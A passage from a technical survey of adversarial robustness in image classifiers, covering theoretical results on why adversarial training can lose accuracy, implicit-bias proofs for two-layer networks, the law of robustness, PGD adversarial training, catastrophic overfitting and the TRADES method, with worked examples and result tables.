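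With few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line. The line passes close to the right value at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and is wrong only at the rare points beside the whole numbers. Adversarial training needs a more complicated function, because the prediction has to be flat around each training point. With 40 examples it produced a staircase that was often wrong at new inputs. With 25,000 examples the training set contained every whole number, and the robust predictor had lower error than the ordinary one.

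The objective is convex and has no bad local minima, so a failure of optimisation cannot explain the result. With small samples, training on randomly chosen perturbations instead of the worst ones increased the error by a similar amount. When the staircase was flat, with one right output for all inputs, the simple function was also the robust one, and adversarial training reduced the error at every sample size. The increase in error therefore depends on whether robustness requires a more complicated function.

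Adding unlabelled inputs removed most of the loss in accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues fitted an ordinary predictor, used it to label 1,000 further inputs, and then trained robustly on all the data. This method, robust self-training, works here because the straight line already gives nearly correct labels at the whole numbers. Those labels provide the missing examples of where the steps go.

### When more data widens the gap

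Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the gap in clean test performance between adversarially trained and ordinary models can grow as training data accumulate. They again use two Gaussian classes, but measure performance by a linear loss, −y(w·x), with every weight limited to the range from −W to W. The gap is the adversarially trained model's loss on clean test data minus the ordinary model's.

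Under this loss, each feature's weight can be set separately, using the average of the feature times the label over the training set. Ordinary training gives the feature a weight of W if this average is positive and −W if it is negative. Adversarial training does the same if the average is further than ε from zero, and otherwise gives the feature a weight of zero.

With very few examples, ignoring a feature does little harm because ordinary training often gets the sign wrong anyway. As n grows, ordinary training gets the sign right more often, so ignoring the feature does more harm. If ε is below the feature's true mean μ, the feature's sample average eventually settles above ε, adversarial training starts to use the feature, and the gap between the two methods closes. If ε is above μ, adversarial training eventually ignores the feature for good, and the gap keeps growing towards a positive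 limit.

For one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, at a radius of 0.7, the gap is about eleven times as large with 16 examples as with one, but less than half as large with 256 examples as with one. At a radius of 1.2, it is about ten times as large with 16 examples as with one, and sixteen times as large with 256.

Chen and colleagues go too far, even for their own data model, when they conclude that the trade-off is "provably unavoidable" for existing adversarial training. In that model, the gap vanishes with enough data if ε is below the mean of every useful feature. They also measure the gap in linear loss rather than error rate. A classifier that uses only half of its features has smaller scores and therefore a worse linear loss, but it may still predict nearly every label correctly.

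The best predictor in the staircase problem is already robust, so both kinds of training approach it as the amount of data grows. In the Gaussian model with a large ε, however, the two objectives have different solutions, and more data only brings each trained model closer to the solution to its own objective.

It is harder to determine which case applies to images than the separation figures suggest. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between whole images by the pixel that differs most, whereas the threshold in Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to each feature separately. Two classes can therefore be far apart as whole images even when many weak features have means below ε. The fragile features in Tsipras and colleagues' model are weak in this way, and a classifier adversarially trained with the linear loss would eventually ignore them all.

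## Proofs about training: which low-error solution gradient descent finds

Training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists and the data are enough to identify it. Many settings of a large network's parameters give the same low loss, and some are far more robust than others. A training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. Most researchers who study implicit bias try to explain why trained networks generalise so well. A smaller group of theorems, mostly about two-layer networks, shows that the same bias can lead training to non-robust solutions.

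As the section on low average error explained, large weights along directions perpendicular to every training input can make a linear model fragile without affecting its training loss. Gradient descent leaves the weights along those directions at their random starting values, because each step adds only a combination of training inputs. According to *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved a related result for data in a low-dimensional subspace, where training gives a non-robust solution, but smaller initial weights or a penalty on their Euclidean norm increase robustness to perturbations perpendicular to the subspace.

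### A large margin with small parameters

If a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the largest ℓ2 distance to the nearest training example. No linear classifier is more ℓ2-robust on the training set. The theorems about networks show that with just one hidden layer, gradient descent can fail to find the most robust classifier.

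A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where each term is one neuron. Let θ be the list of all the parameters vⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ. Two papers, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

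minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y).

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. A solution to the problem has a large margin relative to the size of the parameters, whereas robustness requires a large margin relative to the slope of f.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows the difference on d mutually perpendicular training examples of length √d, half of them positive and half negative. One network has a neuron for each example, with a bias that keeps it inactive on all the others. A second network has neurons in the same directions but no biases. We can add a third, with one neuron for the sum of the positive examples and another for the sum of the negative ones. All three can output exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. The table gives their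 properties for d = 3,072, after rescaling the two layers to minimise ‖θ‖² without changing the output.

| Network | ‖θ‖² | ℓ2 change that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with bias | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One neuron per example, no bias | 111 | 1.4 |
| Two neurons, one per class | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The examples have length 55, so a change of 1.0 is less than 2% of their length. In the network with biases, a small perturbation affects only one neuron. In the network without biases, all the other neurons are exactly at the threshold where they become active, and a perturbation can activate all the neurons of the opposite class at once. Vardi and colleagues use a perturbation of length 2√2, which changes this network's output from +1 to −1.

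Their theorem covers every stationary point. Suppose that n training examples of length √d are nearly perpendicular and that each class has a fixed share of them. Then one perturbation of length at most order √(d/n), added to the negative examples and subtracted from the positive ones, changes the predicted class of every example. This perturbation depends only on the data, so it works against every network that gradient flow could converge to, whatever its width. Yet a network with n neurons can classify the same examples correctly and withstand perturbations of length of order √d.

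The theorem allows at most (d + 1)/3 examples when they are exactly perpendicular. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the effect persists well beyond this limit. Even with d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 at d = 1,000, a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the answer on every example close to the minimum margin, and at least 92% of examples were that close. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, the experiments could only measure robustness on training examples.

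### Clusters and fresh examples

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to fresh examples. Their data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each example is a random cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise, and all examples in a cluster share a label. The classes are far apart, so a failure here cannot be due to overlap, as it can in the model by Tsipras and colleagues.

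With at least k(ln d)² training examples, and under some further conditions, every stationary point of the margin problem has standard risk close to zero, even if the network has many more parameters than training examples. But if each class contains a constant fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of length O(√(d/k)) flips the network's answer on almost every new example. As before, the same perturbation, up to sign, works for all examples and all such networks.

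A robust alternative needs only k neurons. Neuron j has weights 4μⱼ/d and bias −2, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, so it is active on its own cluster and almost never on another. For nearly all fresh examples, no change of length up to √d/8 alters this network's prediction. Even a nearest-neighbour rule would be robust if the clusters were tight, with noise of standard deviation 1/√d in each coordinate. Moving an example closer to another cluster than to its own would then take a change of order √d, whereas a much smaller change alters the trained network's prediction.

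### Neurons that learn averages

The proof by Frei and colleagues describes only where training ends. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps on similar data, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres. They fix the second layer, giving half of the neurons equal positive weights and the other half equal negative weights, and train only the first layer. Each neuron's weight vector ends up close to a multiple of the average of all the cluster centres in its class.

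The gradient shows roughly why. For each example on which a positive neuron is active, a step adds a multiple of the example to the neuron's weights if the example is positive and subtracts a multiple if it is negative. At the start, noise makes the neuron active on some examples from each cluster, so its weights move towards all the positive centres at once and away from all the negative ones. Clusters with a smaller share in the average have a higher loss and so affect the next steps more, which evens out the shares. Once the average separates the two classes, the loss is low and further training does little to make neurons specialise.

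Averaging works well on clean data but makes the score too steep. We can scale the network to output 1 at each positive centre and −1 at each negative one. At a positive centre, the whole score comes from that one cluster, but an adversary can move a little along the directions of all k centres together. The score then falls by √(k/d) per unit of distance and reaches zero at a distance of √(d/k). For d = 3,072 and k = 100, that distance is 5.5, whereas the midpoint between two centres is 39 away. A network with one neuron per cluster avoids this because its score near an example depends on only one centre.

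### Finer labels and a different activation

The averages form because the two labels don't distinguish the clusters within a class. Li and colleagues trained a similar network to predict the cluster, then grouped its predictions into the original two classes. They prove that each neuron now aligns with a single centre, and that the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

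Finer labels alone do not guarantee this. The same paper describes a network in which the output for each cluster responds to its own centre and, half as strongly, to every other centre in its class. This network predicts the cluster correctly on nearly all fresh examples with a tiny loss, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) still makes it misclassify. Gradient descent reaches the robust solution only because, with finer labels, its implicit bias favours that solution.

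Li and colleagues also divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one deep network with the two group labels and another with all ten labels. When both networks had only to identify the group, the one trained with ten labels was more robust to ℓ2 attacks. They found the same for odd and even digits in MNIST. This agrees with the theory but does not show that averaging was the cause, since ten labels carry more information and could help in other ways. They looked for averaging directly in the last two layers of a network whose earlier layers had been pretrained on CIFAR-10. With two labels, each neuron's weights aligned about equally with all five classes in its group, while with ten labels they aligned mainly with one class.

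Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the activation. Each neuron outputs

max(0, w·x)^q / ‖w‖^(q−1),

which is the ordinary ReLU when q = 1. A larger q reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions.

A class with 50 perpendicular centres of length 1 shows how this could favour specialised neurons. A weight vector of length 1 that points at a single centre gives an output of 1 on that centre's cluster and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.02. A vector of the same length that points at the average of all 50 centres has a cosine of 1/√50 with each of them, so its output on every cluster is about 0.14 when q = 1 but only 0.003 when q = 3. The averaging neuron therefore has the larger average output when q = 1, the two are equal when q = 2, and the specialised neuron has the larger average output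 when q = 3. This fits Min and Vidal's conjecture that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the individual centres if q is at least 3 and not too large.

Their robustness theorem concerns hand-constructed classifiers. With centres of length 1, the classifier built from individual centres withstands changes of almost √2/2, half the distance between two centres, while the averaging classifier fails for changes just above 1/√k. Robustness for trained networks depends on the conjecture and on experiments, although the abstract presents it as a result. Li and colleagues later proved the corresponding conjecture for the ordinary ReLU, in their own setting with a fixed second layer.

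### The conditions behind these proofs

The theorems require much higher dimensions than the experiments do. With perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the assumption by Frei and colleagues allows two clusters only if d is at least about 1.4 million, and 100 clusters only if d is above 8 billion. With noise of standard deviation 1/√d, the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 would allow nine clusters. Li and colleagues need d to grow at least as fast as k^10, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions if we ignore the constant factor. But in their experiment on artificial data, averaging appeared with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, so the conditions are probably much stricter than the effect requires.

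Another limitation is that theorems about stationary points describe a limit that gradient flow may approach very slowly. If the distance from the limit shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. To get close, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10^−30 and raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations, which is unusual in practice. The analysis by Li and colleagues avoids this problem but needs very small initial weights and learning rates.

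None of the theorems covers deep networks or photographs. Frei and colleagues also assume data that is almost linearly separable, so high accuracy does not require a hidden layer. They conjecture that the result also holds with many more clusters, when no linear classifier would work. The proofs show that standard training can miss a robust solution of modest size, but not how much of the fragility of image classifiers comes from this.

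### The law of robustness

In the clustered data, a robust network needs only one neuron per cluster. But Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that when the labels are noisy and the model fits the noise, it may have to be far larger to be robust. They called this result a universal law of robustness.

Suppose that the labels are numbers between −1 and 1 and that, for a given input, they vary around their mean with an average variance of σ². No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on fresh data. If its training error is clearly below σ², it has fitted some of the noise. For a model with p parameters and n examples in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, the law states that the Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

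L ≈ √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the model fits.

The argument counts how many functions the model can represent. For many high-dimensional distributions, an L-Lipschitz function varies by only about L/√d around its mean, so its chance correlation with the label noise, averaged over n examples, is about L/√(nd). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, and the best correlation among them is about L√(p/(nd)). Fitting a fixed share of the noise requires a correlation that does not shrink as n and d grow, so L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

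CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each. For a model with p = n parameters, roughly enough to fit the labels, L is at least of order √d, or about 55. With p = nd, or about 154 million parameters, the lower bound falls to order 1. If the model outputs exactly +1 or −1 on the training examples, the margin condition from the section on low average error guarantees robustness up to a distance of 1/L, which is at most about 0.018 for the small model and 1 for the large one, ignoring constants.

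The law assumes isoperimetry, the property that Lipschitz functions of the input vary little. Gaussian data have this property, but real images may not. The law also assumes noisy labels and a model whose parameters are bounded and whose output changes smoothly with them. It gives only a lower bound on L, so a large model can still have a large L. A model with a large L is not necessarily fragile near typical images. Frei and colleagues note that training can lead to a non-robust solution however wide the network is.

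Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss. Let r̂ be the average training loss on clean examples. Within distance ε, an L-Lipschitz model's output changes by at most Lε, so its worst-case training loss is at most (√r̂ + Lε)². On fresh data, the worst-case loss is at least σ². The gap between them is therefore at least

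σ² − (√r̂ + Lε)².

For instance, with σ² = 0.25, r̂ = 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. The bound is 0.21 when ε = 0, so the guaranteed gap comes entirely from fitting noise, and a larger radius only weakens the bound. The lemma proves that a smooth model which fits noise must do worse on fresh balls than on training balls, but not that robustness makes the gap larger.

More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L that do not assume isoperimetry. Their general bound is of order n^(1/d), as in earlier work by Wu and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is almost no constraint. A refined bound also depends on the radius, but it is informative only if n^(−1/d) is small. In 3,072 dimensions, reducing n^(−1/d) to 0.1 would take 10^3,072 examples. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the link between model size and robust generalisation remains open.

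### Implicit bias in robust ERM

Robust ERM removes the solutions with errors in the training balls, but usually many others remain. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove which one a linear model reaches when some linear classifier is right throughout every training ball. They analyse steepest descent, a family of methods that differ in the norm they use to measure the size of a step. In the limit of small steps and long training, steepest descent under a given norm finds the weights that minimise

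‖w‖ subject to a margin of at least 1 throughout every training ball,

where ‖w‖ is measured in the same norm. Ordinary gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, uses the ℓ1 norm.

The choice matters because an ℓ∞ adversary can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. Suppose that every positive training example has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with value 0.1, and that negative examples have the opposite signs. Ordinary gradient descent spreads the weights over all the features, and changing each feature by 0.18 is enough to reach the decision boundary. With robust ERM at ε = 0.05, gradient descent raises this distance only to 0.24. Coordinate descent uses only the strong feature and reaches a distance of 1. Both methods classify every point in the training balls correctly, but the gradient descent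 solution tolerates much smaller differences between new examples and the training data. When ε is at least 0.1, gradient descent also drops the weak features and finds the same classifier as coordinate descent.

Even against ℓ∞ attacks, whether the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm is the better choice depends on the data. Tsilivis and colleagues compare bounds on the robust risk for the two norms. If the true weights and the inputs each have s nonzero entries out of d, the part of the bound due to the perturbation grows as εs for ℓ1 and as ε√(sd) for ℓ2. With s = 4 and d = 512, these are 4ε and about 45ε. But if the inputs have few nonzero entries and the true weights have many, the ℓ2 bound is better.

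In simulations with 512 features and dense weights and inputs, the optimisers generalised about equally well under ordinary ERM. Under robust ERM with few training examples, their robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, in favour of coordinate descent. This advantage was larger than the bounds had suggested for this kind of data.

Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. If each weight of a linear model is written as a² − b² and gradient descent trains a and b, the model can still represent the same classifiers. But the smallest value of a² + b² that gives a weight w is |w|, so a small ℓ2 norm of the new parameters means a small ℓ1 norm of the weights. In the simulations, gradient descent also had a smaller robust generalisation gap on this model than on the ordinary one. The proof is slightly incomplete, since it guarantees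 only a stationary point.

For neural networks, Tsilivis and colleagues rely on experiments. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s, using 250 MNIST images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and so changes every parameter by the same amount. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent's robust accuracy on fresh images was 4.1 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. Without perturbations, the choice of method made little difference.

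The theorem for linear models would not have predicted this result. In those models, sign descent minimises the largest weight, which tends to spread the weights over many features and so makes ℓ∞ attacks more effective. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the order was reversed and gradient descent gave better robust accuracy, with a larger advantage at fewer training images and larger radii. An optimiser that suits one architecture can therefore be the wrong choice for another, and no theory yet predicts which to use for deep networks.

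## Controlled experiments: standard training against adversarial training

Adversarial training approximates robust ERM by searching each training example's ε-ball and training on the worst point it finds. Researchers can compare standard and robust ERM by training the same network on the same data with and without this search. However, a weak search can distort the comparison during both training and evaluation.

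### The algorithm

The objective is the min-max problem from the first section, with the n training examples in place of D. The usual way to search each ball for the highest loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

z ← P( z + s · sign(gradient of loss(θ, z, y) with respect to z) ),

where s is the step size and P moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. Training then repeats the following steps.

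1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example (x, y), pick a random starting point z in the ball around x.
3. Take K steps of PGD from z, keeping the parameters θ fixed.
4. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to θ at the points that the search reached.
5. Move θ a small step against this gradient and return to step 1.

Without steps 2 and 3, this is ordinary training by gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) uses K = 7, a step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

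### One update by hand

A logistic model with two features shows the effect of the search. The weights are w = (2, −1), the example is x = (0.5, 0.2) with label y = +1, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, and the step size for the weights is 1. The loss is log(1 + e^(−y·w·x)), and a gradient step at a point z adds c·y·z to the weights, where c = 1/(1 + e^(y·w·z)).

The score at x is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the model classifies x correctly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Lala and colleagues (2018), shows that the lowest score in the ball is w·x − ε‖w‖₁. This robust margin is 0.8 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.10, so the model misclassifies at least one point in the ball.

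A standard step uses x itself, where c = 0.310, and adds (0.155, 0.062) to the weights. An adversarial step first moves each feature by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, which gives z = (0.2, 0.5). The model is wrong at z, so c rises to 0.525 and the step adds (0.105, 0.262).

| | Weights | Score at x | ‖w‖₁ | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (2, −1) | 0.80 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
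| After a standard step | (2.155, −0.938) | 0.89 | 3.09 | −0.04 |
| After an adversarial step | (2.105, −0.738) | 0.90 | 2.84 | +0.05 |

Both steps raise the score at x by about the same amount. But the standard step mostly increases the first weight, which also makes the score steeper, while the adversarial step mostly shrinks the second. The second feature should get little weight because its value of 0.2 is smaller than the radius, so an adversary can reverse its sign.

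On this single example, standard training is only slower than adversarial training, since a second standard step brings the robust margin to +0.02. Over a whole distribution, the two objectives can have different solutions, as in the Gaussian models described earlier, and in that case no number of standard steps is enough to reach the robust solution.

For a linear model, one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient reaches the worst point exactly. In a network, the gradient changes along the way, so PGD takes several shorter steps.

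### Why the gradient at the worst point

The worst point in the ball depends on the weights, but step 4 treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this under certain conditions. Write g(θ, η) for the loss at x + η and φ(θ) for its maximum over the ball. The theorem requires that the ball be closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exist everywhere and vary continuously with both θ and η. If the maximum occurs at a single point η*, then

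gradient of φ at θ = gradient of g(θ, η*) with respect to θ.

The worst point may move when the weights change, but for a small step this adds only a negligible amount to the loss.

The theorem is weaker when several points tie for the worst loss. The rate at which φ changes in a direction h is then the largest value of h·(gradient of g) over the tied points. Madry and colleagues nevertheless state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the robust loss, as long as the gradient isn't zero. They prove that the robust loss rises along the gradient and infer that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference fails at a corner such as t = 0 on the graph of |t|, where the function rises in both directions.

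A logistic model can fail in the same way. Take w = (1, 0), x = (0.4, 0.1), y = +1 and ε = 0.3. The second weight is zero, so every point (0.1, t) with t between −0.2 and 0.4 gives the lowest margin, 0.1. Suppose the search returns (0.1, 0.4). A training step of size 1 on that point changes the weights to about (1.05, 0.19), and the adversary can now lower the margin to 0.07 by moving the second feature to −0.2. The robust loss therefore rises even though the search found a worst point, and it would also rise with a smaller step.

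*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary and proposes a method that combines the gradients at several adversarial points. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to apply this method to language tasks, with the weights of the combination chosen to approximate the steepest descent. In the example above, a step using one third of the gradient at (0.1, 0.4) plus two thirds of the gradient at (0.1, −0.2) leaves the second weight at zero and raises the robust margin.

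In the early stages of training on CIFAR-10, the method of Latorre and colleagues increased robustness faster than PGD training. But PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

For a logistic model, the failure is temporary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that when the loss at each fixed input is convex in the weights, the gradient at any worst-case input is a subgradient of the robust loss. Even a small step against a subgradient can raise the robust loss, but a small enough step always brings the weights closer to any fixed weights with a lower robust loss.

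Networks lack this protection because their loss is not convex in the weights. ReLU units also make the gradient discontinuous, and PGD may stop at a point that does not have the highest loss in the ball. Madry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a discontinuity, and that a local maximum is at least the worst point in its own part of the ball. The second argument applies only to that part. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states a version of the theorem for losses that are not differentiable everywhere. This version still requires an optimal point, and a point that is not optimal can give a gradient of zero, which stops training.

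*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply and relies on the method working well in practice. Convergence proofs exist for simpler cases, such as two-layer networks on linearly separable data (Mianjy and Arora, *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*). *AT-Field* (2026) argues that gradient descent can cycle instead of converging, because lowering the loss on some training examples can raise it on others.

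### The 2017 comparison

Madry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. A small convolutional network with standard training had 99.2% clean accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. The same kind of network with PGD training had 98.8% clean accuracy, 95.6% under the same single-step attack, and 89.3% under the paper's strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts.

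A CIFAR-10 experiment compared three ways of training a small and a wide version of one network, testing all six resulting models on the same 10,000 images at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Small | One-step adversarial | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Small | PGD adversarial | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
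| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | One-step adversarial | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The comparison between standard and PGD training isolates the effect of the objective. The architecture and the photographs are the same, so the standard network's 3.5% cannot be due to a lack of capacity or data. PGD training raised this to 45.8% at a cost of 7.9 points of clean accuracy. For the small network the cost was 13.3 points. The paper does not report repeated runs for these figures, but gains of more than 40 points are too large to be chance. (These are results from 2017, and later models are considerably more robust.)

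Capacity mattered even more on MNIST. The smallest network tested, with only two filters in its first layer, learned the task under standard training but gave every image the same label under PGD training. This fits the staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues, where the robust function was more complicated than the accurate one.

Madry and colleagues also found that the first layer of the robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer therefore did little more than compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. Schmidt and colleagues' binary model also supports thresholding. But thresholding was not enough to make a network robust. When Madry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand and trained it in the standard way, PGD could fool it on every test image.

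"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests whether projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the worst points by running it from 100,000 random starts in the epsilon-ball around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, yet their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Based on this result, the paper conjectures that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses gradients. The experiment is good evidence that restarting PGD with the same loss rarely finds a much higher loss, but it can't rule out misclassified points that a search with a different loss would find, and later attacks do find some.

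### When the search is too weak

A weak attack can make a network look robust when it isn't, as with the networks trained on one-step attacks. The wide network classified 95.1% of images correctly under the attack used in training, but 0.0% under PGD. It was also more accurate on images perturbed by the one-step attack than on clean ones. Madry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. A one-step attack uses the correct label and produces a narrow set of perturbations, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

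A single direction in the ball is enough to show how an error can survive. Let t be the distance from x along this direction, measured in units of ε, and suppose that the margin is

0.5 − 3t(1 − t) for t between 0 and 1.

At x the margin is 0.5 and falling steeply, so the attack takes a full step to t = 1, where the margin is again 0.5 and the model is right. But halfway along the step the margin is −0.25, so the model is wrong there. Training on the end point does nothing to remove this error, and the measured loss does not reflect it. PGD with shorter steps would stop near the middle.

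This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is usually sudden. During one-step training, a network first becomes more robust to PGD, then loses nearly all of that robustness, often within a short stretch of training, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with a wide network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using a 50-step PGD attack to detect the collapse. Training with ℓ2 perturbations of radius 32/255 did not collapse, but it gave only limited protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

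They propose that the collapse happens when a few pixels dominate the gradient. An ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the full ε, however small its gradient, whereas an ℓ2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. They measure the effective number of pixels by

PR₁ = (‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)²,

where v is the gradient with respect to the input. If all d entries have the same size, PR₁ is d, and the two kinds of step point in the same direction. If 100 of 3,072 entries have the same size and the rest are negligible, PR₁ is about 100, and the angle between the two steps is about 80 degrees. Most of the ℓ∞ step then goes into pixels where the gradient carries almost no information.

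The method uses norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and picks the norm according to the gradient. A fixed norm close to ℓ∞ only delayed the collapse, while norms closer to ℓ2 prevented it but gave less robustness. These results support a link between the norm and the collapse, but they are weaker evidence that concentrated gradients are the cause. An earlier remedy by Wong and colleagues, which starts the single step from a random point, becomes less effective as the radius grows.

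A search with more steps can still miss errors, because it may be maximising the wrong quantity. Engineers usually maximise the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With three or more classes, this loss can be higher at a point the model classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies. Suppose that at one point the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The model is right, with a loss of 0.92. At another point it gives the correct class 0.45 and the other two 0.55 and 0. The model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so even a perfect search for the highest loss would miss the error.

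Cross-entropy suits training because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so pushing it down also pushes down the 0-1 loss. It suits an attack less well, because an attack tries to cause errors and a high upper bound does not imply an error. Mianjy and Arora therefore let the attack maximise a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, also start from the 0-1 loss and give the attack and the training different objectives. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the quality of the inner search directly affects how robust the trained classifier is.

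### TRADES: a separate weight for each kind of error

PGD training uses only the perturbed points, so a user can't choose how much clean accuracy to give up except by changing ε. Zhang and colleagues start instead from their decomposition of the robust risk into the standard risk and the boundary error. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max { loss(f(x), f(z)) : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }.

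The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples. The second, weighted by 1/λ, measures how far the model's output can move within the ball.

With two labels, the second loss decreases as f(x)·f(z)/λ increases, and it is at least 1 when that quantity is zero. If x is on the correct side of the boundary but within ε of it, some z in the ball has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to f(x), so the product is at most zero and the loss is at least 1. The average of the second term is therefore at least as large as the boundary error, and minimising it pushes that error down. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions. In a test on MNIST 1s and 3s, the two sides of their bound differed by less than 0.007.

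The search differs slightly from ordinary PGD. At z = x the two outputs agree, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore adds tiny random noise to x before the first step.

Training one network on CIFAR-10 with different weights gave the following results under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
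|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robustness requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, but raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points and loses about 5. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points under attack and lost 0.25 points of clean accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to MNIST being an easier task.

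With a wide network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under attack. Madry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% and 47.0% in the same test. At a weight of 1, TRADES did better than that network on both measures, with 88.6% and 49.1%. The two groups trained their networks separately, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between rows of the table.

The second term contains no label, so TRADES can also use unlabelled images. However, the term rewards consistency even when the model is wrong at x. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a later method, MART, that addresses this drawback by treating correctly classified and misclassified examples differently.

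### Lower and upper bounds on the robust risk

Measured robust accuracy overestimates true robust accuracy by an amount that depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their wide TRADES network, with the weight of 6, against several attacks at the same radius. It scored 56.4% under 1,000 steps of PGD but more than 81% under two other well-known attacks. Testing with only those two would have overstated its robust accuracy by about 25 points.

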